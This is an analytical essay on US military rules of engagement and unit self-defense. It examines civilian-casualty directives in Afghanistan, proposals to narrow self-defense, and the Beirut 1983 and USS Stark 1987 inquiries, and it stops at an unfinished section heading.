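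The 2010 study found that civilian casualties from air attacks fell by about half between the first six months of 2009 and the same period in 2010, even though more troops were fighting. Shootings at checkpoints and around convoys rose, however, so the total number of civilian casualties caused by ISAF stayed roughly level. Felter and Shapiro report a 28 percent fall over the year after the directive, but they include casualties caused by Afghan government forces and cover a different period.

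The effect of the written directive is harder to determine. Felter and Shapiro date the start of the decline to late May 2009, about five weeks before McChrystal signed the directive and before he had formally taken command. The Harvard-led team noticed that his text differed little from earlier ones and suspected that his constant questions about civilian deaths had mattered more. If so, the benefits and harms that people attribute to the rules may be partly due to McChrystal himself.

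Neither work measures whether the directive got more soldiers killed. The 2010 study contains a chart titled "Number of TF Casualties per Operation", about a special operations task force that had changed its methods to harm fewer civilians, but Pentagon reviewers blacked it out. They left in the study's conclusion that the task force had reduced civilian casualties while maintaining or improving its effectiveness. An effective unit can still lose more of its own people, so that conclusion doesn't show whether more soldiers died.

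Felter and Shapiro have indirect evidence for restrictions. In Iraq, after a typical incident in which the US-led coalition harmed civilians, insurgents made about two extra attacks in the average district over the next two weeks. In 2007 and early 2008, the coalition also received about 1.6 fewer tips from the public in that province in the week after such an incident. An ISAF team that studied Afghanistan in April 2010 found that attacks on coalition forces stayed higher for fourteen weeks after ISAF killed civilians. Felter was not a neutral observer, because he had led ISAF's counterinsurgency advisory team, which did that study and also promoted restraint to the troops. A unit that pushes into a hostile valley will also probably both harm more civilians and attract more attacks, so the harm may not cause the attacks, though Felter and Shapiro treat the link as causal.

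If they are right, restraint gets some soldiers killed and saves others. Suppose a platoon calls off an air strike that would have killed a family, and loses a man in the longer firefight that follows. If the strike had killed the family, their neighbors would have attacked other platoons over the next few months. The platoon knows whom it lost, but nobody can name the soldiers its decision saved. That may be one reason the 2010 team found most of the doubts about restraint among soldiers below the rank of captain.

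Restrictions meant to protect civilians can also fail to do so. Felter and Shapiro concede that limits on firepower protected the Taliban, who caused most of the civilian deaths, and that this probably contributed to the rise in total civilian deaths that year. Petraeus's revision suggests that a commander can reassure his troops without giving up on protecting civilians. He made protecting civilians and service members equal moral duties, and stressed that nobody would lose the right of self-defense. Shortland, in *Recounting the Dead*, found that the civilian casualties ISAF caused still fell overall between 2010 and 2013, although the pattern differed between air and ground operations. ISAF was also handing over much of the fighting to Afghan forces in those years, so the revision doesn't account for the whole decline.

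### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Early in his tenure, Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on air strikes and on the use of special operations forces. That directive and the delegation in Yemen changed what a mission allows and who approves it. Hegseth also changed who gives commanders legal and civilian-protection advice. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), he replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians, and the department rolled back its restrictions on antipersonnel landmines. The organization fears that these changes weaken compliance with the laws of war. It did not claim to have shown that they had unlawfully increased the danger to civilians, but said it would try to find out.

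On 28 February 2026, during the opening strikes on Iran, a bomb or missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them students. Ben Rhodes, a former Obama adviser, blamed looser rules of engagement. When the Washington Examiner reported on the strike a week later, American investigators thought that US forces were probably responsible but had reached no final conclusion about that or about the role of the rules. Looser rules could make such a strike more likely, but so could outdated intelligence, since the building had once been part of a naval base.

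Just Security argues, in response to Hegseth, that he sees the rules as a junior infantry officer would, at a level where soldiers get orders without the reasons for them. Those reasons include keeping allies and public support, which a platoon leader is badly placed to judge. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limits serve no purpose, but it doesn't help the Rangers outside the compound, who may have accepted the purpose and still needed a quicker or better decision.

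Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war against Iran as head of US Central Command, took a different line from Secretary Hegseth in a memo dated 26 May 2026. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), published in June, quotes him as writing that commitment to the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality." His spokesman called the memo a general reminder. Cooper was defending the law, and a critic of restrictive rules can agree with him while objecting to limits that go further than the law. Hegseth made that distinction harder to maintain on 13 March, when he promised "no quarter" for the enemy. Refusing quarter means refusing to take prisoners, which is a war crime.

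*Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) argues that overcautious rules can endanger troops and loose ones can lead to civilian deaths, so the Pentagon should judge rules by whether they are clear and effective. The evidence from Afghanistan mostly supports this, because much of the trouble there came from rules that troops had misunderstood or that someone lower in the chain of command had added.

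### The data that would settle it

To learn whether restrictions raise a force's own losses, researchers would need the number of its troops killed and wounded in each engagement. Yearly totals are not enough, because the United States was sending tens of thousands of extra troops to Afghanistan while the rules tightened, and more fighting would have raised losses under any rules. Researchers would also need the time of every request for air or artillery support, the time of the answer, and the reason for any refusal, so that they don't blame the rules for refusals that had other causes, as at Ganjgal. They would also need a record of which limits the troops believed they were under, since that belief makes them hesitate.

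Researchers would do best to compare similar units that came under a new restriction at different times. They might also compare American and allied units in the same province, which worked under different definitions of self-defense, though their equipment and missions also differed. They would have to track attacks on every unit in the district for at least fourteen weeks, because stopping at the end of the firefight would count the soldiers lost because of restraint but miss any it saved. The military's files probably already contain much of this data, and researchers could make a modest start with the blacked-out chart.

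## The case for a narrower definition of self-defense

Hegseth and Parks complained about the approvals a unit needs before it can attack a target. Other critics, many of them military lawyers, worry about self-defense, the one kind of force that needs no approval. The broader the definition of self-defense, the more easily a unit can use it to get around the limits on its mission.

In Afghanistan, ISAF had numbered rules for attacking people who showed hostile intent but were not about to attack. A military lawyer told Colonel Gary Corn, an Army lawyer who worked on a draft revision of the SROE, that units often didn't ask headquarters for permission to use those rules. Instead, they stretched the meaning of "imminent" and fired in self-defense. Some units reportedly practiced "baited self-defense", drawing insurgents out so that the self-defense rules would apply.

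In the best-known case, Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base in Kunduz, ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers in September 2009. The trucks were stuck in mud, but he reported "troops in contact", the label for forces facing an immediate threat. The strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians who had come to collect fuel. In *When Looks Could Kill*, Gaston (2017) used more than 75 interviews to compare how American, French, German and British forces used self-defense in Afghanistan. A senior commander told her that under the restrictions of the time, Klein could get the aircraft only by claiming self-defense. Germany's definition was among the narrowest in the coalition, so a narrow definition doesn't stop a commander from misusing the label.

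American forces have also used self-defense to justify large strikes outside declared war zones. In March 2016 they bombed a training camp in Somalia, killing an estimated 150 alleged al-Shabab fighters. They said they were preventing an imminent attack on African Union troops they were supporting. Officials in Washington must have agreed beforehand that American forces could defend those troops, but that is a much smaller decision than agreeing to bomb a camp full of people.

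### Corn's argument

Corn starts from the idea that soldiers act for the state. Like a police officer, a soldier uses force with the state's authority even when protecting himself, so the state may set conditions on that force. Many officers instead see self-defense as a natural right that no order can remove. The international lawyer Gaggioli (2018) also treats it as an inherent right that rules of engagement cannot limit.

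Corn illustrates the disagreement with the case of First Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who was supposed to return an Iraqi detainee to his home area and release him. Behenna instead took him to a remote spot in the desert, interrogated him at gunpoint without authorization and shot him dead. He claimed the man had lunged for his pistol. A court-martial sentenced him to 25 years, and a military appeals court held that he had lost the right of self-defense by unlawfully assaulting the detainee. In 2013, thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that a service member in a combat zone should not automatically lose the right of self-defense because his conduct was unauthorized. Corn thinks they misunderstood where a soldier's authority comes from, and he partly blames the SROE they had trained on.

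His second complaint is that the SROE apply one test to very different situations. The peacetime naval rules of 1981 used hostile act and hostile intent to decide when forces could act in national self-defense. The drafters were thinking mainly of a surprise Soviet attack on American carriers, and they left a captain's defense of his own ship outside the document. The SROE later applied the same two criteria to units and individuals. Corn gives the example of a soldier guarding a food distribution point after a disaster, facing a desperate mob. The soldier may well need to defend himself, but the mob isn't making war on the United States, so the law on when nations may fight doesn't help him decide whether to use force.

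The third step concerns the word "imminent". The traditional test comes from the Caroline affair of 1837, when British troops burned a steamer on the American side of the Niagara River because it had been carrying Canadian rebels. Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." NATO's rules still define "imminent" in similar words. In 2002 the Bush administration argued for a looser test for nations, because waiting for certainty about a terrorist attack could be disastrous. Three years later the SROE defined the word for the first time, and under that definition an imminent threat need not be immediate. Corn sees a direct link between the two changes. He takes no position on whether presidents should use the looser test, but he objects to letting every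 platoon use it.

If a soldier's authority comes from the state, the state may make it either narrow or broad, so the first step alone does not show that the United States has to narrow it. For that, Corn relies on human rights law, which forbids arbitrary killing and, outside armed conflict, generally allows deadly force only as a last resort against an immediate threat to life. A defender of the SROE could accept Corn's account of soldiers as agents and still dispute how strictly that law binds troops abroad. The argument is also weaker at sea, because Corn accepts that an attack on a warship can reasonably count as an attack on the nation. A destroyer captain might therefore keep broader authority to use force than a platoon handing out food.

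### What Corn would change

Corn's sample rule would let service members use deadly force only as a last resort, when strictly necessary against ongoing or imminent violence likely to cause death or serious injury. He would delete the standing permission to treat force that impedes the mission as a hostile act, and would stop telling commanders that they have an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. The government could still make that defense a duty as a matter of policy.

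Corn would then move individual and unit self-defense out of the standing rules and into the supplemental measures, so that each mission had its own version. A unit that had to defend itself before anyone had issued those measures would presumably have no written rule to rely on. He answers that US forces nearly always deploy under specific orders, which generally include rules of their own, though he admits this part of his plan is debatable. For wars, he would add a separate measure on attacking civilians who join the fighting.

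Together, the proposed changes would narrow what a unit may do without asking permission, but also give commanders clearer and in some ways broader authority to attack in wartime.

### Self-defense as the legal basis for combat

The wartime measure is meant to correct a habit that also worries other military lawyers. Before the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, the Marines' rules declared no force hostile and limited Marines to self-defense. But the rules also treated anyone openly carrying arms in the area as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and allowed Marines to attack him. A Marine could therefore shoot an armed man who hadn't noticed him and call it self-defense. Corn believes the drafters meant to protect civilians, since the insurgents were hiding among them, but the rules in effect let Marines attack a class of people on sight.

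Under the law of armed conflict, civilians already lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, whether or not they are about to hurt anyone. Lawyers disagree about how much this rule covers. The American military reads it broadly, to include acts that substantially help an enemy keep fighting. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), by two American military lawyers, Cherry and Rizzotti, says that this rule, not self-defense, is the proper basis for most shooting at civilians who join a fight. They find almost nothing about soldiers' self-defense in the Geneva Conventions. Yet many soldiers, and some of their lawyers, have come to believe that soldiers may fire only in self-defense.

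Corn fears that soldiers will call too many things self-defense, while Cherry and Rizzotti fear that soldiers will hold fire on lawful targets. Their example is a man who has just been in a firefight and is leaving the scene. Self-defense no longer justifies shooting him, but the rule on direct participation in hostilities may. Both mistakes are plausible, and the same unit could make both.

The confusion also affects proportionality, which means something different in each body of law. Under the law of armed conflict, the expected harm to civilians from an attack must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, while the SROE's self-defense test limits force only to what the defense requires. Suppose two gunmen fire from a house with a family inside. A commander who applies only the self-defense test might ask whether a bomb is more than he needs to stop the gunmen and never weigh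 the harm to the family against the value of stopping them, though the law of armed conflict would still require him to. Gaston suspects that self-defense, as American forces have used it, may protect civilians less well than the law of armed conflict does.

Some lawyers would still allow self-defense claims in combat. Gaggioli thinks a soldier on trial for a killing can't plead self-defense for a lawful act of war by a regular combatant in a war between states, but may plead it in all other cases, which would include much of the fighting in Afghanistan. Corn concedes that the law of armed conflict would have justified the vast majority of the engagements he criticizes. He worries more that troops will take the habit of invoking self-defense to places where there is no war. A military lawyer told him that soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division arrived in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake with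 an overly aggressive idea of self-defense from their recent tours in Afghanistan.

### A man digging beside a road

Suppose an American patrol in a war zone watches a man digging beside a road at two in the morning. The table shows whether each test would most likely allow the patrol to shoot him as the facts change.

| What the patrol sees | Hostile intent under the SROE | Direct participation in hostilities | Corn's sample rule, with "imminent" read as immediate |
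|---|---|---|---|
| He digs, and nothing else suggests a bomb | No | No | No |
| He is burying a bomb, and the next convoy is due in seven hours | Probably yes | Yes | No |
| He is holding a detonator as a convoy approaches | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nothing milder would stop him |
| He has buried the bomb and is walking home | Doubtful | Disputed | No |

The definition of "imminent" matters most in the second row. With seven hours left, the patrol could stop the convoy, arrest the man or send for a bomb disposal team, so killing him isn't a last resort. Under the SROE, the patrol can still treat the threat as imminent. Under the rule on direct participation, the timing of the convoy doesn't matter, because laying the bomb is itself part of the fighting.

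The first two tests give similar answers in that row, but different people may make the decision. A patrol can act against hostile intent on its own authority. If it has to rely on a mission rule about direct participation, a senior commander can reserve the decision or attach conditions to it. In the last row, shooting the man would leave the bomb in the ground, which makes it hard to call the shot defensive. Lawyers disagree about how long he remains a lawful target for having laid it.

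Gaston asked her interviewees about a similar case. Americans generally said they could fire if they had reason to believe a man was planting a bomb. Some had needed less in the early years in Iraq. One commander recalled that "just having a shovel was enough." A French military lawyer thought a man seen planting a bomb was showing clear hostile intent, but said French troops would never shoot him without first calling for an order. Germans who served after mid-2009 were more likely than the French to say they could fire in theory, though they were seldom sure enough to do it. One German commander had intelligence about where a bomb would be laid and wanted to post a sniper there. His lawyer wouldn't approve the shot in advance, because the target might turn out to be a farmer.

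British practice changed the most. British troops in the early years described firing at suspected bomb layers as commonly accepted. In July 2007, after many civilian deaths in Helmand, Britain put its forces on peacekeeping rules, and for most of the time afterward they needed special authority to fire at anyone who was not an immediate threat.

### Who absorbs the first blow

Defenders of the broad trigger reply that a soldier who has to wait for an immediate threat may be killed before he can respond. Some of Gaston's European interviews support them. A German commander said that in early 2009, if a man seemed about to shoot, his troops would have waited for him to fire first. Another German soldier was on high ground when he saw armed Taliban getting into firing positions. His unit asked permission to shoot, but its superiors refused because the fighters were not yet an imminent danger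 to the soldiers. Narrow rules can also lead to civilian deaths. A human rights investigator told Gaston that French troops sent to the Central African Republic to prevent massacres had too little authority to stop armed gangs from committing them.

Corn could answer that troops in these cases needed better mission rules, not a broader definition of self-defense, but leaders can withdraw mission rules. A military lawyer who served with British troops in Helmand in 2008 said that getting permission to act on hostile intent typically took days of observation and a lot of paperwork, and many units stopped asking. American troops could still act on hostile intent under the same ISAF policies because their rules counted this as self-defense. The best practical objection to Corn's plan is probably that American soldiers would be in the same position as the British if the United States narrowed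 self-defense and a nervous government then suspended the wartime measure. To reduce this risk, Gaston recommends that countries with narrow self-defense rules make the hostile intent rules harder to suspend than other permissions to attack.

Bonnie Docherty, a human rights lawyer interviewed in PHAP's *Hostile intent and civilian protection*, thinks a proper reading of hostile intent could protect civilians without weakening troops' right to self-defense. If she is right, much of the harm came from how soldiers applied the rule, and changing the definition would help less than Corn hopes.

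Part of the dispute is purely legal, and casualty counts cannot settle it. It concerns whether a soldier's right of self-defense comes from the state, the UN Charter or human nature, and whether the law requires "imminent" to mean immediate. Existing law gives little help with the first question. Gaston (2019) points out in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium* that the law of armed conflict does not address self-defense, and that few states have fully explained the basis for their own forces' right to it.

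Other parts are empirical: whether a narrow trigger gets more soldiers killed, whether it saves civilians, and how often units claim self-defense to avoid asking permission. The interviews and individual cases in Corn and Gaston show that units have made such claims, but not how often. Germany's change of rules in the summer of 2009 is the nearest thing to an experiment, because one army in one region went from strict self-defense to rules that let it act on hostile intent. Researchers could compare its losses and the number of civilians it harmed before and after the change. They would have to account for the worsening security around Kunduz, which was one reason Germany changed the rules.

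## Whether the right of unit self-defense holds in practice: Beirut 1983 and USS Stark 1987

Hegseth and Corn disagree about how much force American commanders should be free to use, but both sides of that argument tend to assume that the right of unit self-defense works as written. In the text, unit commanders "always retain" the right, and no higher commander can take it away. The Department of Defense instruction also makes unit commanders responsible for training their people in when and how to use it.

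In Beirut in 1983 and aboard USS Stark in 1987, Americans had the right of unit self-defense and did not use it. Many people blame restrictive rules for both losses. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987), published a week after the attack on the Stark, likened the two cases and criticized the Marines' rules in Beirut for not keeping pace with their mission. The official inquiries only partly support blaming the rules.

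### Where the right comes from

No treaty sets out a right of unit self-defense, so lawyers disagree about its source. Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, examines the two main candidates. (He was a State Department lawyer, writing in his private capacity in 2012.)

One possible source of the right of unit self-defense is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of war, thinks a soldier who returns fire is exercising that national right on a small scale. Trumbull's best objection is that a nation can waive its own right, but the United States and many other countries say that no rule of engagement can limit the unit's right. South Korea, for example, decided not to fight back in 2010 after a North Korean torpedo sank one of its warships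 and killed 46 sailors. If a captain's right were only part of the nation's right, his government could presumably waive it too and order him to hold his fire under attack. Trumbull therefore concludes that the two rights must be separate.

Trumbull has other reasons for distinguishing unit self-defense from national self-defense. UN peacekeepers may defend themselves, although the UN is not a state. A nation can also delay its response, as the United States did when it waited from 11 September until 7 October 2001 to strike Afghanistan, while a unit has to respond to the attack it faces. Trumbull imagines troops who learn that the men behind earlier attacks on their patrols are meeting in a warehouse. Unit self-defense probably doesn't permit the troops to destroy the building unless those men are about to attack again. States must also report acts of national self-defense to the Security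 Council, but no government files a report every time a patrol returns fire.

Trumbull therefore places the right in customary international law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. NATO's rules recognize the right, as did the UN's rules for its forces in Liberia and Somalia. The San Remo Handbook, a guide to rules of engagement by American, Canadian, Australian and British military experts, also treats it as universal. Australia's military calls a commander's discretion to defend his unit "non-derogable", meaning nobody may suspend it.

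Trumbull's sample of rules of engagement is good evidence of what militaries believe, but weaker evidence of what governments do when the right becomes inconvenient, partly because most rules are secret and the sample is small. Germany never abolished its troops' right of self-defense in Afghanistan, but it defined an imminent attack so narrowly that the right was of little use until someone shot at them.

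The American definition of "imminent" is broad enough to avoid that problem, but the right has other limits. A unit commander may restrict how his own people defend themselves. Orders that aren't about self-defense can matter as much, such as those that set the unit's alert level, the number of sentries at each post, and whether sentries keep magazines in their rifles. A sentry who has to load his rifle first still has the legal right to defend himself, but he needs several more seconds to do so.

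### Two cards in Beirut

The Marines went to Beirut in September 1982 as part of a multinational force sent to help the Lebanese government regain control of the city. Their mission was "presence", and most people welcomed them at first. A year later, militias were shelling their base at the airport and snipers were killing Marines on the perimeter. After the truck bombing of 23 October 1983, the Secretary of Defense set up an inquiry under a retired admiral, Robert Long. The DOD Commission (1983) interviewed more than 125 witnesses, and its report is the best account of what the rules were and how the Marines understood them.

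The original rules came from the American headquarters for Europe, which adapted them from its peacetime rules. They allowed force in self-defense, but commanders had to seek guidance from higher authority first unless there was an emergency. They defined a hostile act as an attack with weapons but left the term "hostile threat" undefined. Beirut is therefore an imperfect test of today's standing rules, which define hostile intent and don't require a commander to ask before defending his unit.

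In April 1983 a truck bomb destroyed much of the US Embassy in Beirut and killed more than 60 people. The Marine commander asked for rules to protect the buildings that had taken over the embassy's work, and within a week the headquarters in Europe expanded the definition of a hostile act at those buildings to include any attempt to breach a barrier or roadblock. The Marines guarding them carried the new rules on a Blue Card. Marines everywhere else, including the airport, carried a White Card, which had no rule about vehicles breaking through a barrier and required them to call on local forces to help in all self-defense efforts.

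The headquarters in Europe thought the airport Marines had always had the same authority. When their commander asked for permission to fire on speeding vehicles, just after the October bombing, it replied that the existing rules covered this. In November the fleet proposed spelling out the authority to act against anyone trying to force their way in, and got a similar answer. No order had removed the right of self-defense, but the commander didn't know how far it extended.

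His confusion was reasonable, because if self-defense already allowed Marines to shoot at a truck crashing through a barrier, it is hard to see why the embassy guards needed a special rule for it. The headquarters explained afterward that guarding the embassy went beyond the force defending itself. That is a respectable legal distinction, but the Commission thought the headquarters should have explicitly extended the May rules to the whole force.

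Comparing the two cards is also close to an experiment, because some of the same Marines served under both. The Commission interviewed Marines who had stood guard in both places and found that those at the airport had come to see the terrorist threat there as less dangerous. It concluded that their rules had conditioned them to respond less aggressively to unusual vehicles. This is some of the best evidence that the wording of a rule affects the people it governs, though the embassy guards had an obvious reason besides the card to worry about trucks. Nobody attacked the embassy guards with a truck that autumn, so their readiness to fire was not tested.

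Training may have increased the difference. The U.S. Marine Corps' *US Marines in Lebanon 1982-1984* describes commanders repeatedly using drills and "what if" sessions to teach the men the card's ten rules. The dangers covered by those rules, which the men may have learned well, didn't include a truck at full speed.

### The seconds at the airport

The White Card told Marines on post to keep a loaded magazine in their rifles, with no round in the chamber. Following this instruction would have helped, but the Marine commander had ordered the sentries at Posts 4 to 7, inside the compound, to keep their magazines out. Martins notes that this contradicted the card they carried.

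The commander told the Commission that he had made this choice to prevent an accidental shot from hurting a civilian. About 1,000 civilians worked at the airport, and some 3,000 vehicles drove in and out every day. He considered his mission more diplomatic than military. Every Marine the Commission interviewed was uneasy about the order, and the sentries from Posts 6 and 7 were the most outspoken.

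The truck came between those two posts at about 6:22 on a Sunday morning. It sped up across a public parking lot, turned, flattened a wire barrier and drove through an open gate toward the building where some 350 men lived and worked. The sentry at Post 7 heard it hit the wire and at once suspected a bomb. He put a magazine in his rifle, chambered a round, raised it and aimed, but by then the truck was inside the building.

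The Commission doesn't give a total time, but its figures allow an estimate. Witnesses put the truck's speed at over 35 miles an hour, and the roadway outside the perimeter was some 330 feet from the building. At a steady 35 miles an hour, the truck would have covered that distance in six to seven seconds. It then stood in the lobby for a second or two before it exploded.

Other men spent those seconds working out what they were seeing. A Marine just back from patrol heard the engine and assumed it was a friendly truck. The sergeant of the guard was facing the other way. When he turned and saw the truck, he wondered what it was doing inside the perimeter, then ran through the lobby shouting at everyone to hit the deck.

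With a magazine already in place, the sentry at Post 7 might have had time for a few shots, but they might not have stopped the truck. He had a rifle, and none of the guard posts had an anti-tank weapon. The bomb had the force of more than 12,000 pounds of TNT, and the Commission believed it would probably still have caused major damage and significant casualties even if the driver had died at the wire and it had gone off in the roadway. A solid barrier farther out, or fewer men in the building, would probably have saved more lives than a loaded rifle.

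### What the Commission blamed

The Commission spread the blame widely. It faulted the battalion commander for putting about a quarter of his men in one building and for relaxing the alert procedures. Security that morning didn't meet the written requirements for either of the two middle levels of alert. The Commission faulted the Marine commander for accepting both decisions and for the order about magazines. But it found that circumstances beyond the two officers' control had influenced them. The force received more than 100 warnings of car bombs between May and November, with little detail about how or when an attack might come. Nobody briefed the Marine commander on the specifics of the embassy bombing until after his own headquarters was destroyed.

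The building had seemed a sensible choice because its steel and concrete had protected everyone inside from months of shelling. The Marines also filled about half a million sandbags to strengthen their positions against the kinds of attacks they had already experienced.

The Commission also blamed the higher headquarters for leaving security to the local commander. Senior officers had visited the airport, but none of their visits led to a recommendation for better security. The general attitude was that the local commander alone should decide how to protect his force, and that it would be improper to tell him how. After the embassy bombing, a team of security specialists from the European headquarters went to Beirut and improved the protection of another American office, but nobody asked the team to look at the Marines. Deference to the commander on the scene usually helps him defend his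 unit, but here it meant that nobody questioned why the Marines' rifles were unloaded.

The Commission concluded that nobody had given the Marine commander a single set of rules for countering vehicle bombs, and that the mission, the original rules and the two cards together had created a "mind-set" that left the force less ready. A House subcommittee emphasized carelessness more. According to Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing*, the subcommittee's report described the open gate, the unloaded rifles and the warning signs that the guards had missed. A truck had circled the parking lot with its lights off at five that morning, and five minutes before the attack somebody drove up and photographed the building.

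### An aircraft that had not been a threat

The crew of the Stark had much more time than the sentries in Beirut. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where Iraq and Iran were attacking each other's shipping. The United States was neutral but leaned toward Iraq. An Iraqi Mirage F-1 flew down the Gulf and fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the Stark, killing 37 sailors.

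Captain Glenn Brindel gave his account soon afterward in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The aircraft had been under observation since it was 200 miles away. If it flew straight at, say, 500 knots, it would have needed about 24 minutes to reach the ship. The Stark's crew radioed the pilot two warnings. Two or three minutes after the second, a lookout saw the first missile coming. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*, unnamed officials said the ship had failed to take the proper evasive action.

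The Stark carried anti-aircraft missiles, decoy launchers, and a Phalanx (a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles at close range), but the crew fired none of them.

Brindel said that under the rules Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly and he could fire only if one showed hostile intent. He thought his crew had acted correctly but lacked the information to attack the aircraft when it was ten miles away. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, disagreed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* quotes his finding that the rules were enough for the ship to warn the aircraft and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit." The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that Sharp also found the ship's weapons and sensors could have defended it if the crew had used them properly.

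Sharp placed the fault in the ship's leadership and readiness. Brindel told congressional investigators that he had been in his quarters during the attack. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was in charge of the combat information center, the room where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons. Sharp recommended a court-martial for Brindel, but Admiral Kelso, who decided the case, chose a lesser disciplinary proceeding. Brindel's and Moncrief's Navy careers ended, and Stars and Stripes (1987), the military newspaper, reported that both officers accepted accountability for the ship's "lack of readiness" and for inadequate measures to protect it.

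That autumn Brindel blamed the equipment instead. *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a letter in which he admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but said the radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. A Navy inquiry that blamed the rules or the equipment would have embarrassed the Navy, and Brindel was defending himself by blaming his radar. But even in this letter, as reported, his main complaint wasn't that his orders had stopped him from firing.

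### Why nobody expected the missile

The Naval Institute article offers a better explanation than the rules or simple laziness. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The Mirage's approach looked typical, and Iraq was practically an ally. The article argues that Brindel had the authority to take earlier and stronger action but did not expect to need it.

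The crew could draw some comfort from 330 flights without an attack on an American warship, though less than it seems. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a clean record of that length is still compatible with a risk of up to about 1 percent per flight. At more than one flight a day, that could mean an attack on an American ship every three months or so. (The real risk to any one ship was smaller, because many of the flights presumably came nowhere near it.)

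Iraqi pilots were also regularly firing anti-ship missiles in crowded waters, so the danger was that one of them would make a mistake. The Iraqis later told American officials that this had happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, the pilot believed he had fired at an Iranian ship and learned the truth from the news the next day. He also said he had heard neither radio warning, although the Iraqis described his English as good. The American team was not allowed to question him, so this is Iraq's account of what he said.

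If the Iraqi pilot did not know he was aiming at an American ship, a watch officer on the Stark who asked himself whether Iraq meant to attack the United States would have correctly concluded that it did not, and the ship would still have been hit. The term "hostile intent" in the rules can lead an officer to ask that question, but the definition covers anyone who is about to use force, as this pilot was, whatever he thought his target was.

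### The rules, the readiness and the expectations

The two main inquiries reached different conclusions about the text of the rules and similar ones about readiness.

| | Beirut, DOD Commission | USS Stark, Sharp's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules | Partly at fault: no single set of rules against vehicle bombs, and two different cards | Not at fault: sufficient for the ship to fire first |
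| Readiness | At fault: empty rifles, relaxed alert procedures, too many men in one building | At fault: the crew did not properly use weapons that could have defended the ship |
| Expectations | At fault: a peacekeeping "mind-set", which the rules encouraged | Partly at fault: Sharp charged the captain with "laxness" |

Restrictive rules partly explain the losses in Beirut but explain little about those aboard the Stark. No rule in Beirut forbade the sentry at Post 7 to shoot at the truck, and he was getting ready to fire. The rules did their harm earlier, by shaping what the Marines and their commander prepared for. The Stark's crew had clearer authority to fire and minutes rather than seconds to act, but nobody aboard seems to have expected to use that authority.

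The Navy's first response fits this reading. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quotes President Reagan as saying that American warships in the Gulf now had orders to defend themselves. Admiral Bernsen, the commander there, said his ships were on heightened alert but the rules of engagement had not changed. If he was right, ships could become much harder to surprise under the same rules. But the Pentagon later revised the rules, which suggests that some officers thought they could be confusing even if they were sufficient.

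### Farsi Island and the Red Sea

Under the current standing rules, two crews have also chosen not to fight and survived. On 12 January 2016, two small US Navy boats sailing from Kuwait to Bahrain strayed into Iranian waters near Farsi Island, where one had engine trouble. Armed Iranian boats surrounded them. The Americans had machine guns but did not fire, and Iran held all ten sailors overnight before releasing them unharmed. The officer in charge reportedly told investigators that he hadn't thought anyone needed to die over a misunderstanding. The Navy's investigation criticized the crews' planning, navigation and readiness, as well as the leadership above them.

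The rules call unit self-defense an obligation as well as a right, and a strict reader could say the officer failed to meet it when Iranian crews pointed weapons at his boats. But he was outgunned and inside another country's waters, and a firefight might have killed most of his sailors. The obligation must allow an officer to judge that shooting would be a poor way to defend the unit. It is harder to answer the criticism that poor preparation had left him with so few choices.

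By contrast, ships in the Red Sea fought off the Houthis' missiles and drones from late 2023. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely reportedly used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away. Its crew worked under the same standing definition of unit self-defense as the sailors at Farsi Island. But the Red Sea crews had been expecting attacks for weeks and also had orders to protect merchant shipping, so their record is better evidence about alert crews than about the written right. Alertness didn't prevent mistakes, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg accidentally shot down an American fighter, whose two aviators survived.

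### How to test a written right

Inquiries follow disasters, so they examine the ships and bases where self-defense failed. They rarely examine cases where a crew noticed a similar aircraft approaching, prepared its weapons and watched the aircraft turn away. That makes it hard to tell whether a written right of self-defense changes what people do.

Other American captains in the Gulf in 1986 and 1987 met Iraqi flights under the same rules as Brindel. If their logs survive, researchers could compare how far away each aircraft was when the ship first warned it, whether the captain went to the combat information center, and whether the crew readied the Phalanx. If the captains behaved very differently, the differences came from something other than the text of the rules.

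The Navy could also run an experiment in its simulators, with every crew facing the same set of approaching aircraft, most of them harmless. Some crews would get a plainly worded right of self-defense and others a hedged one, and only some would start with weapons ready. Half would be told in their briefing that the aircraft belonged to a friendly country, and half that that country's pilots sometimes hit the wrong ship. With every combination covered, researchers could compare missed threats and false alarms among crews with the same readiness and briefing to see how much the wording mattered. Sailors in a simulator know that nobody will die, so they may hesitate less than they would at sea.

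A simpler test would work for sentries. An inspector could visit a post unannounced, ask the Marine what he may do if a truck breaks through the wire, and time how long he takes to ready his rifle. The inspector should then ask the local commander and officers at the headquarters that wrote the rules the same question. In Beirut in the summer of 1983, their answers would probably have differed.

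## How reliably hostile intent can be read

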